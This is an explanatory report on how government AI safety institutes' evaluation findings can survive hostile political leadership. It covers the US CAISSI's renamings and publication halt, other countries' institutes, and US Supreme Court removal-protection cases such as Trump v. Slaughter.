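# Making expert AI risk assessments survive hostile changes of leadership

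## What does it mean for an expert finding to survive a change of leadership?

Several governments now run bodies, generally called AI safety institutes, that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon. Britain set up the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had tested more than 30 models by the time of that report and had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. An international network of these institutes, formed in November 2024, has ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union.

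The people who do this testing mostly work for a minister or a president, and eventually some of them will report something their superiors do not want to hear. A hostile change of leadership occurs when new leaders arrive, or sitting leaders change their position, and want an expert body's findings withdrawn, hidden or reversed for reasons other than technical error. Leaders of any party can be hostile to a finding in this sense. Statisticians, vaccine advisers and climate scientists faced this problem long before AI evaluators did.

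### Findings, recommendations and decisions

A finding is a statement of technical fact or estimated risk. On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two new OpenAI models broke into it on every completed run, and an older one never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). A recommendation is advice on what to do about a finding. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave one when it responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Whether to pay for stronger public networks, or to restrict the models, is a policy decision for ministers. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report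 factsheet* makes the same distinction when it says AISI's evidence will "inform policy decisions".

Elected leaders may properly change the advice and the decision. Both depend on how much risk a country should bear, who should bear it and what it is worth giving up to avoid it, and voters are entitled to choose leaders who answer those questions differently. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Assn. v. State Farm*, a 1983 US Supreme Court case about the withdrawal of a car safety standard, Justice William Rehnquist wrote that a change of administration at the polls is "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its programmes. He still expected the agency to give a rational explanation, and McKarcher (2008) points out that the Court has never fully endorsed his broader claim. Even on Rehnquist's view, an election can change how an agency weighs costs and benefits,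 but not a finding such as how many runs a model completed.

Regulators of chemicals and other health hazards have distinguished risk assessment from risk management for decades. A 1983 report from the US National Academies, usually known as the Red Book, urged agencies to keep the two conceptually separate. Assessment means working out what to expect under what circumstances, and management means deciding "what, if anything, to do about it" (Mercatus Center, 2012). According to the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), the Red Book also called for agencies to publish written assessments before making decisions and to have outside scientists review the assessments.

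The line is less clear than this suggests. The National Academies' Red Book committee acknowledged that when data are thin, assessors have to choose among plausible inferences, and that policy choices may help guide them. AI evaluators face the same difficulty. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task. The limit keeps results comparable over time but, as AISI acknowledged, understates what the models can do. A new minister who thinks the limit is wrong has a legitimate complaint. The way to pursue it is to state the objection, have someone rerun the test with a different limit and publish both results.

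### Six pressures on a finding

Suppose an institute asks 60 people with no security training to each try to break into a mock company network. Thirty have the help of Model K, a new frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time), and the other thirty have only a search engine. Eighteen people succeed with the model and six without it. The institute finds that Model K raised novices' success rate in this setting by 40 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 63. A new minister, who has promised to make things easier for the industry, wants to be rid of this finding.

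| Pressure | What it could look like for Model K |
|---|---|
| Dismissing authors | The minister fires the two scientists who ran the trial. |
| Replacing them with loyal appointees | An ally of the minister takes over the institute and rewrites the report's summary. |
| Blocking publication | The finished report stays "under review" until well after the model's release. |
| Deleting published work | Web staff, on instruction, take down the report and its data. |
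| Cutting money or access | The ministry cancels the institute's computing contract, or tells developers they need not hand over models before release. |
| Issuing a contrary finding | The ministry announces that Model K gives novices no meaningful help, without running a new trial. |

These threats differ in how visible they are. A sacked scientist can talk to a newspaper, and somebody usually notices a missing web page, but a review that never ends produces no event to report. Loss of access matters more in AI than in most fields because companies own the models being studied. An evaluator who loses access to an unreleased model can no longer test it, whereas a climate scientist who loses a grant can still measure temperatures.

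A contrary finding is the hardest of the six for outsiders to judge, because scientists often contradict each other for good reasons. It is more credible if it comes with a new trial, a published method or a specific error identified in the old work.

### Four tests of survival

Whether the Model K finding survives depends on which of four tests we apply. The first is whether people outside the leadership's control can still read it. The second is whether a competent outsider can still check it, by repeating the trial or going through the records. The third is whether anyone still uses it to make decisions. The fourth is whether it is hard to contradict, because a leader who denies it must publish reasons, defend them in court or face awkward questions from legislators.

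Suppose two years have passed. A university library kept a copy of the Model K report, so anyone can still read the finding, but it no longer has any effect. Nobody can check the result, because the ministry has wiped the government server that held the mock network and its logs, and the developer has retired that version of the model. The new edition of the government's purchasing guide omits the earlier warning that departments should keep Model K away from sensitive systems. When the minister tells an interviewer that the model was always harmless, no law or procedure requires anyone to reconcile that claim with the report.

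A finding can also stay in use when it can no longer be read. Suppose the minister deletes every copy of the report, but the purchasing rule stays in force because nobody gets round to repealing it. The rule is then vulnerable, because the department has no evidence to defend it with when a supplier challenges it. A finding can instead be preserved and confirmed but not used, as when three universities hold the full data, one of them confirms the result, and no agency acts on it.

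None of the four tests requires a finding to last forever. If a larger trial shows that Model K's advantage was a fluke, the original result should lose its influence, and that would mean the institutions had worked as intended.

### What an AI evaluation leaves behind

An evaluation leaves a written report, a test set, logs, and a record of exactly which model the evaluators tested. What happens to each of these matters, because someone who has only the report can read the finding but do little else with it.

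The report should let a stranger interpret the result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to state the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty in the numbers, and any ties to the developer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting template for chemical and biological tests, is more specific, with fields for how many test items the evaluators used, how they picked them, who or what graded the answers, and how they drew out the model's best performance.

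The logs record everything the model received, produced and did in the test environment. Evaluators often use a second model to grade the first, and the grader's logs matter too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to keep all these logs with the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code and every relevant setting. Without those details, the logs may be impossible to interpret later. The serving company matters because two providers can offer the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

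Different versions of a model can share a name, so the name alone doesn't identify which one was tested. AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint, a snapshot of the same model after further development. The newer checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at an attack simulation that no model had completed before. Anyone who tried to confirm the earlier finding on the newer checkpoint would get a different result, even if both tests were done correctly. The developer normally holds the checkpoints, so an outside checker depends on it to keep the right one.

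Publishing the full test set would help findings outlast the people who produced them. But published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers, and some questions about weapons or hacking are dangerous in themselves. ISED therefore advises evaluators to hold back a large part of their test material and to share sensitive items only with vetted recipients. As a result, the material a checker most needs stays inside the institute, within reach of whoever runs it.

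### Why a finding ages within months

Even a perfectly preserved evaluation describes a model that others soon overtake. The British institute, AISI, tracks how long a hacking task models can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends. A frontier figure of 16 minutes, AISI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the November rate or about an hour and a half at the February rate. AISI warns against treating the curve as a forecast, but it is still a fair guide to how wrong a year-old figure could be.

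Tests also become less useful with age. Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the expected noise on 60 widely used language-model tests. Nearly half were saturated, older tests more often than newer ones. Keeping the questions private seemed to help little, but this evidence is weak because only four of the tests were private. An old score may be correctly computed and still become less informative each year, which *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes as a depreciation of the test's validity.

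Zero Energy shows how short the useful life of a test can be. It took five months to design, build and secure, and the new models solved it the first time the institute tried them. Constantin reported that the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The finding that the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed the test is still true of that model, but it would badly mislead anyone who used it as a guide to what AI could do in December 2026.

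Findings about who can access a capability go out of date just as fast. An evaluator might conclude that a model is dangerous but that its developer controls access to it. That conclusion could be outdated within months, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, according to AISI. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025.

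A hostile leadership can therefore easily weaken old reports without refuting or deleting them. It can decline to build the next test and, after a year, say accurately that the evidence is out of date. So for AI the testing process has to survive along with the document, which requires staff who can design new tests, computing power, and early access to new models. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge", so a successor team would have no settled manual to follow.

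### Statutes, executive orders, money and appointments

How easily leaders can interrupt that process depends partly on what created the body that runs it. In the United States, passing or repealing a statute takes the votes of both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. An executive order is a written directive from the president alone. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that no statute grants a general power to issue such orders; American practice accepts the power as inherent in the office. A later president can revoke an order by signing another one.

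A body created by executive order can later be established by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2010) gives the example of the Homeland Security Council, which President George W. Bush created by executive order on October 8, 2001, and Congress established by statute the following year. After that, a president could not abolish the council unless Congress changed the law.

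A body created by statute still needs money, which Congress provides through appropriations, the usually annual laws that permit agencies to spend. An executive order cannot authorize spending beyond what Congress has appropriated, so a president cannot create a well-funded testing body by order alone. Even a body with a firm statutory basis can shrink to nothing if Congress stops funding it. Many small offices have no budget line of their own and are funded from a larger agency's budget, so that agency's head largely decides how much they get.

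The president nominates the most senior officials and the Senate confirms them. Congress can let the president or a department head fill lesser posts alone, and most staff below that level enter through civil-service hiring. A statute can require a director to have technical qualifications or give the post a fixed term. Some statutes also provide for-cause protection, which allows dismissal only for listed faults such as neglect of duty. When a post falls vacant, an acting official can often run the body for months without a Senate vote.

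Many bodies have no statute or executive order of their own. A minister or agency head sets them up as units inside an existing department. The British institute, AISI, for example, describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a government can ordinarily reorganise a directorate without asking Parliament for a new law.

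## How exposed are today's AI safety institutes?

The US institute has had three names since 2023, and in 2026 the government chose three people to lead it. No statute established it. Its history is the fullest record so far of what political superiors can do to an AI testing body, and includes several of the six pressures.

### From executive order to new mission

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and in November the Commerce Department opened the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, its standards agency. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says the order created the institute, while Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) says the department created it at Biden's direction. Mitchell's account fits better with the fact that the institute stayed open after President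 Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and rescinded the order (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*). Because the department had set up the institute, it could keep it running, but it could also rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress.

The first threat was to staffing, which belongs in the same category as cuts to money or access. In February 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted employees on probation, which typically lasts for the first year at a US agency. According to Meyer, that included most of the institute's staff because the institute was so new. A general cut like this can empty a young testing body even if no one targets its scientists or objects to its results. The institute's director,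 Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST's own director had left at the start of the year.

The institute survived the reported plan, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST, the institute compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave it a new mission, and said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the centre would stay within NIST and be industry's main government contact for testing. The mission statement, still on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page with updated terminology, focuses the centre on "demonstrable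 risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also covers hidden backdoors in rival countries' systems and resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

This change doesn't quite fit any of the six pressures. Nobody withdrew a finding, and elected leaders are entitled to decide which dangers a public body should study. But the centre's mission affects which findings it produces. Every model evaluation it is known to have published on its own since the renaming has been of a Chinese model.

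### Two directors in one spring

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre, and dropped him within days. According to a Washington Post account relayed by MeriTalk (2026), officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk.

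The Commerce Department's account is milder. Mitchell's sources said that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead, and an official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The two accounts conflict on whether Burns had really started the job. Axios wrote that he was reportedly out after four days. The department didn't give a motive, so the accounts don't conflict on that point.

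One reasonable objection to appointing Burns is that the centre tests Anthropic's models, so a director who recently worked there has a conflict of interest. Agencies often handle such conflicts by keeping the official out of matters that involve the former employer, but that would have been awkward in a small office with so few companies to test. Neither account mentions a finding that anyone disliked, so Burns was not dismissed over a result. The case does show that the director can be dismissed at will, without a stated reason. A director who did produce an unwelcome result would have no more protection than Burns had.

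Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, and the coverage of his time at the centre contains no accusation that he changed a result, so it would also be unfair to call him merely a loyal appointee.

Under Fall, the centre gained access to more models. On May 5, 2026, it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI had not joined when other large developers agreed to work with the institute in 2024. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), the agreements allow testing before release, and developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators need such versions because they can learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to answer.

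This access depends on voluntary agreements. NIST acknowledged that the department had renegotiated earlier ones to match the commerce secretary's directives. A later secretary could renegotiate the agreements again, and a company that disliked its results could decline to take part.

### The instruction to stop publishing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026) summarised the story. The pause was to last while agencies carried out a new executive order, which invited companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. The centre could still test models and share the results inside government.

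Whatever the motive, the instruction blocked publication. The administration could cite a security concern, because there was worry at the time that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal's sources also described a dispute over responsibilities, with some officials thinking the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. If so, the centre risked losing its role as well as its audience. A testing body can lose its role gradually, without anyone announcing a closure.

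Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). There is no public evidence that he left over the halt. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head of the centre while also serving as director of NIST, which had announced his confirmation earlier that month (NIST, 2026). The department expected to name a permanent director of the centre in the coming weeks.

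In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, though some had continued. The centre's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese open-weight model, is dated July 8, but it cites the company's market value as of July 17, so it must have been finished or revised after July 8. On July 23 the centre and Britain's AISI released a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which they updated on August 12.

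The instruction therefore either had exceptions or applied mainly to American companies' models. The second explanation fits the published record, but no official has confirmed it.

The centre published some results for American models anyway, because it used those models as a comparison. The GLM-5.2 report includes scores on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The centre had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so their scores are higher than an ordinary customer could get.

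The Kimi K3 assessment is less specific. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, against 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". CAISI doesn't name those models in the written results, so an outsider can't easily confirm their average.

Findings about the Chinese models are also easier to check because outsiders can rerun an open-weight model. The GLM-5.2 report helps by recording the version, hardware and settings the centre used, although several of its tests remain private. Repeating a test of an American model with its safeguards off would require the developer's cooperation. The government has been most willing to publish the findings that outsiders could come closest to producing themselves.

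### How many evaluations reached the public?

NIST said in its May 2026 announcement that the centre had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It did not say how many had led to published reports, and far fewer than 40 such reports are known.

Five stand-alone model evaluations are known from before the June halt. The institute and its British counterpart jointly published two in late 2024, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The centre then published the DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025, one on Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that November, and one on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. The five reports focused on seven models in total.

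If each model counts as one evaluation, the public saw fewer than one in five evaluations. This figure is rough because NIST has not explained what it counts as an evaluation, and the reports on Chinese models also include scores for American ones.

When the June instruction came, most of the centre's results had never been public, and its last known stand-alone reports on American models were about 18 months old. No rule obliged the centre to publish, so it could keep a result private without an order from the White House. The instruction still mattered because it turned a habit of selective publication into a policy, and because the press learned of it. Congress might not have noticed if the centre had instead published a little less each month.

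Nobody appears to have deleted the older work. The GLM-5.2 assessment was still on the centre's page on November 24, 2026. Saved copies of NIST's website show CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro online in June 2026 and its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking online in March 2026. The GLM-5.2 report still refers readers to the 2025 DeepSeek report for descriptions of several older tests. A saved copy proves only that a page was up on that date, but neither Gizmodo nor the later press coverage reports any removals.

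### A third name and a line to the White House

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" on websites and in reports and other non-statutory documents. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence" and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes* (2026) that the order leaves existing statutes and earlier documents unchanged. By October 28, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) was calling the centre the "recently renamed" Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name almost certainly came from the order, which would mean it was adopted between those two dates. The renaming did not alter any finding, but anyone searching for the institute's work now has to know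 three names.

The reporting line was a more serious matter. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, November 8, 2026), two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

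Critics told the Associated Press they feared the centre might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought a link to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Both views could be right. An informal line to the White House risks making a changed result harder to trace, though it isn't one of the six pressures and nobody has shown that it changed a result. An order from the commerce secretary would normally leave a record in the department that an inspector general or a congressional committee could request, while a phone call from the White House may leave none.

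Raman was still acting director, more than three months after the department had promised a permanent one within weeks. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad, since the assessments of Chinese models had appeared after the June instruction. On November 24 the centre requested comments, due by February 22, on NIST's draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers how to measure uplift, the help that a model gives its user. The centre is clearly publishing methods again, if it ever stopped. But the guidance doesn't report how much uplift any particular model gives, and the centre has not visibly resumed publishing stand-alone evaluations of American models.

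One new set of results did come out through a partner, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for models. It worked with the centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. The government chose the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and told FedScoop that they were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%. The models answered most questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous. Scale could announce this in October because it had its own copy of the work, but it keeps the questions private, so outsiders cannot check the scores.

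### Legal footing in other countries

Most other countries' institutes have no stronger legal protection than the American centre, so its weaknesses are a useful guide to theirs. Membership of the international network doesn't protect them either, because the network sets out shared testing practice and each government decides how its own institute is run.

| Body | What created it | Who can remove its head | Must it publish evaluations? |
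|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISSI | Commerce Department decision, 2023 | The department, at will | No |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Government decision, 2024 | Its host agency, under the agency's own rules | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministerial decision, 2023 | Its department, under civil-service rules | No |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Government decision, 2024; a statute now recognises it | Its host research institute | No |
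| EU AI Office | Commission decision, 2024; the AI Act gives it tasks | The European Commission | No, apart from a list of high-risk models |
| EU scientific panel | The AI Act, 2024 | The Commission selects the members | No |

Japan's government opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The agency has a firm legal basis. The minister appoints its chief and may dismiss that person on grounds listed in Japan's general law on such agencies, such as a breach of duty. The institute's executive director ranks below the agency's chief and does not have that protection. Japan's 2025 law promoting AI sets national policy but does not establish the institute, so the government could move the institute's work elsewhere without amending that law.

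Britain's ministers likewise created their institute without legislation, which left them free to change it. In February 2025 they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and, as Meyer reports, announced that it would no longer focus on bias or disinformation spread by AI.

The UK institute's staff are somewhat better protected than its remit. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 generally requires British civil servants to be appointed on merit, and those dismissed unfairly can usually go to an employment tribunal. Tribunals normally award money and only rarely reinstate people, and they have no power to release a suppressed report. Members of the public can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but the government may refuse where disclosure would harm national security or commercial interests, and those exemptions could cover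 much of a frontier model's evaluation.

Yet the British institute has continued to publish, including unflattering results about American companies' newest models. Its legal position is about as weak as the American centre's, so the difference is due to what ministers have been willing to allow. This is somewhat reassuring about current practice, but it is little guide to how the institute would fare under ministers who wanted to hide its results.

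South Korea's AI safety institute is recognised in law, unlike the American and British ones. It opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. A month later, the legislature passed a general AI law, which has been in force since January 2026. Under Article 12, the science minister "may operate" an AI safety institute, whose listed tasks include analysing risks and researching ways to evaluate safety. But "may" leaves the choice to the minister, so a hostile one could let the institute decline without breaking the law. The article also does not protect the institute's head from dismissal or require the institute to publish its findings.

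The European Union has the strongest arrangement of the five, mainly because the law protects the AI Office's work as well as the office itself. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the office by its own decision in January 2024 and placed it within one of its departments. Later that year, the AI Act made the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models and required it to entrust that work to the AI Office. The Commission could reorganise the office on its own, but it would need the European Parliament and the member states' governments to change the act before it could drop those duties. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it and fine a developer that refuses, so testing depends less on developers' goodwill than it does in the United States.

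The office's director, a senior Commission official, has much less protection. The EU's staff rules let the Commission move such officials to other posts or retire them "in the interests of the service", a far looser standard than for-cause protection.

The act also requires a scientific panel of independent experts, who may not take instructions from anyone in their work for the office. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal alert, and the Commission can then investigate. None of the other four systems gives outside scientists a comparable legal right to put a warning on the record. But the Commission selects the experts and decides whether to reappoint them. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The act does not require it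 to publish the panel's alerts or its own evaluations, so the public could learn that a model is on the list without seeing the tests behind the decision.

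## Can a law stop experts from being dismissed?

No law specifically protects the head of any of these institutes from dismissal. Legislatures have often protected the leaders of other expert bodies, usually by allowing dismissal only for cause. In the United States, however, the Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) for the heads of agencies with executive power, meaning the power to carry out the law, for example by making binding rules or bringing enforcement cases. A law could probably protect the leaders of an American AI institute only if the institute lacked that power.

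### How for-cause protection works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had the standard American protections against dismissal. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, no more than three could belong to one party, and the president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Producing an accurate but unwelcome report was not grounds for removal. The president had to allege one of the listed faults, and the commissioner could ask a court to examine the allegation.

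The rule matters most for its effect on experts who are never fired. An evaluator who expects to lose their job over a bad result for Model K, the imaginary model from earlier, has a reason to soften the result or pick an easier test. The Supreme Court made a similar point in 1935, when it wrote that an official who serves "only during the pleasure of another" cannot be relied on to stay independent of that person.

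A fixed term alone gives experts much less protection. The US commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term, but the statute lets the president end it early, as Trump did in August 2025.

Even a valid for-cause rule covers only one of the six pressures. Leaders can still hold back a report, cut a budget or choose a friendlier chair. The rule also protects whoever holds the post, so if a hostile president fills a vacancy with a loyal appointee, that appointee will be just as hard for the next president to remove.

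### The law before 2026

The US Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials but, apart from impeachment, does not specify who can remove them. Courts have had to infer the answer, and their rulings have changed over time.

President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Myers sued for lost pay, and in *Myers v. United States* (1926) Chief Justice William Howard Taft ruled against him. Taft reasoned that a president must be able to remove the people who carry out the laws, because the president has to see that the laws are carried out. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that *Myers* concerned a Senate veto, so it did not decide whether Congress could limit the grounds for dismissal.

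That question reached the Court nine years later in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without alleging any fault. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the executor, saying that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power. It said the commission aided Congress by investigating and reporting, and aided the courts by advising them on remedies. Congress later created dozens of commissions with similar protection against dismissal.

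*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) went further by upholding job protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials and whom the attorney general could remove only for good cause. Prosecution is plainly an executive job, so the reasoning in *Humphrey's* could not justify the protection. The Court instead asked whether the restriction interfered too much with the president's constitutional role, and decided by seven votes to one that it did not. But the Court also remarked that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree, which undercut *Humphrey's*.

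The Court began to narrow the rule in 2010 with *Free Enterprise Fund*, which rejected a double layer of protection. Members of an accounting board could be dismissed only for cause, and only by officials who were themselves protected from dismissal. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court struck down for-cause protection for the single director of a consumer finance agency. The same protection for the single director of an AI regulator would therefore have been open to legal challenge even before *Slaughter*. The Court left two exceptions, one for commissions of experts without substantial executive power and one for lower-ranking officers with limited duties.

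### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no fault and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's*.

Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's opening words on the presidency, which give "the executive Power" to the president alone. Because the president cannot carry out every law himself, he has to act through subordinates, and Roberts argued that he can answer for them only if he can remove them. Roberts read the first Congress's debates of 1789, when it created the first departments, as accepting this view, and *Myers* as confirming it. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court, and the Court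 classed all of these powers as executive. The president could therefore dismiss its commissioners at will.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the dissenters, replied that the Constitution contains no such removal rule. In her reading, the 1789 debate was about whether the president had any removal power, and left open whether Congress could limit it. Congress and presidents of both parties had been creating commissions with removal protections since 1887. She agreed that accountability to the president matters, but thought that stability and impartiality do too, and that the elected branches should decide how to balance them. She noted that without protection, a president can put a bipartisan commission under one party by firing the other party's members. The FTC was by then down to two members.

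Sotomayor lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, among the bodies likely to lose their independence. The board resembles an AI testing body more closely than the FTC does, since it reports causes and makes recommendations but cannot fine companies or set safety standards. The majority said it was not deciding what happens to officials who were not before it, so it is uncertain whether the board will keep its independence.

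### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The same day, the Court voted five to four to make an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In August 2025 Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before taking office. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the law allows removal only "for cause". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority held that this protection is constitutional. The majority also held that the president must give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that a court can keep the governor in office while it reviews the case.

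The majority's reason was historical. The first Congress created a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders, and a second bank with a similar structure followed. Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as the successor to these banks and concluded that the founders had wanted to keep monetary policy away from political interference.

In *Trump v. Cook*, an interim ruling, the Court refused the government's request to suspend an order that kept Cook in her job during the lawsuit. It did not decide whether the fraud allegation was true or, if true, serious enough to justify removal. The Court called the government's definition of "cause" too lenient and Cook's too strict, but it did not fully define the term. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, saw a "serious tension" between the ruling and *Slaughter*.

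An AI institute would struggle to use this exception. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when other bodies claim protection. AI testing has no obvious one. Its closest early equivalent may be the official testing of weights and measures, but in the 19th century that work was done by the Treasury, which is part of the executive branch.

### Three designs for an AI institute

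*Slaughter* leaves one opening. The Court said that an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power" need not come under the removal rule, and that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. All six justices in the majority joined that passage. In a later passage, which Justice Clarence Thomas did not join, Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". He took that phrase from *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case about the commission that oversees election spending. Neither passage upholds protection for any particular body.

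Suppose Congress creates an institute outside the departments, run by five scientists whom the president can remove only for cause, and wants it to examine Model K.

In the weakest version, the institute tests the model only if the developer agrees, then publishes a report and sends it to Congress. No company has to act on the report. This version has the best chance of keeping its protection, because its work is investigative and informative in the ordinary sense. The existing American centre does similar work but would not qualify because it belongs to the Commerce Department, and the exception in *Humphrey's* was for bodies with "no place in the executive department".

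Even this version could fail, because the Supreme Court has described interpreting a statute in order to implement it as the essence of executing the law. A government lawyer could argue that an institute does this whenever it decides which models its statute covers or spends public money on testing them. If the president appoints the five scientists, they will also look more like his subordinates. The argument for protecting them is credible, but the Court has not ruled on whether it applies to a body of this kind.

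Now suppose the institute can compel the developer to hand over Model K. The case law is mixed on whether this is executive power. *Buckley* compared investigative powers to those Congress could give its own committees, which can issue subpoenas (legally binding demands for evidence). *Humphrey's* likewise treated the FTC's investigations for Congress as help for the legislature. In *Slaughter*, however, the Supreme Court said that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties, and a compulsory demand for a model looks very much like that.

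Much would depend on what happens when a developer refuses to give the institute access. If the institute can fine the company or take it to court, it has a power that is executive under *Slaughter*. It has a better case for protecting its experts from dismissal if it must ask a congressional committee to issue a subpoena, though the committee might decline. It could also ask the Justice Department to sue, but a hostile administration could then cut off the institute's access by declining to sue, without firing anyone.

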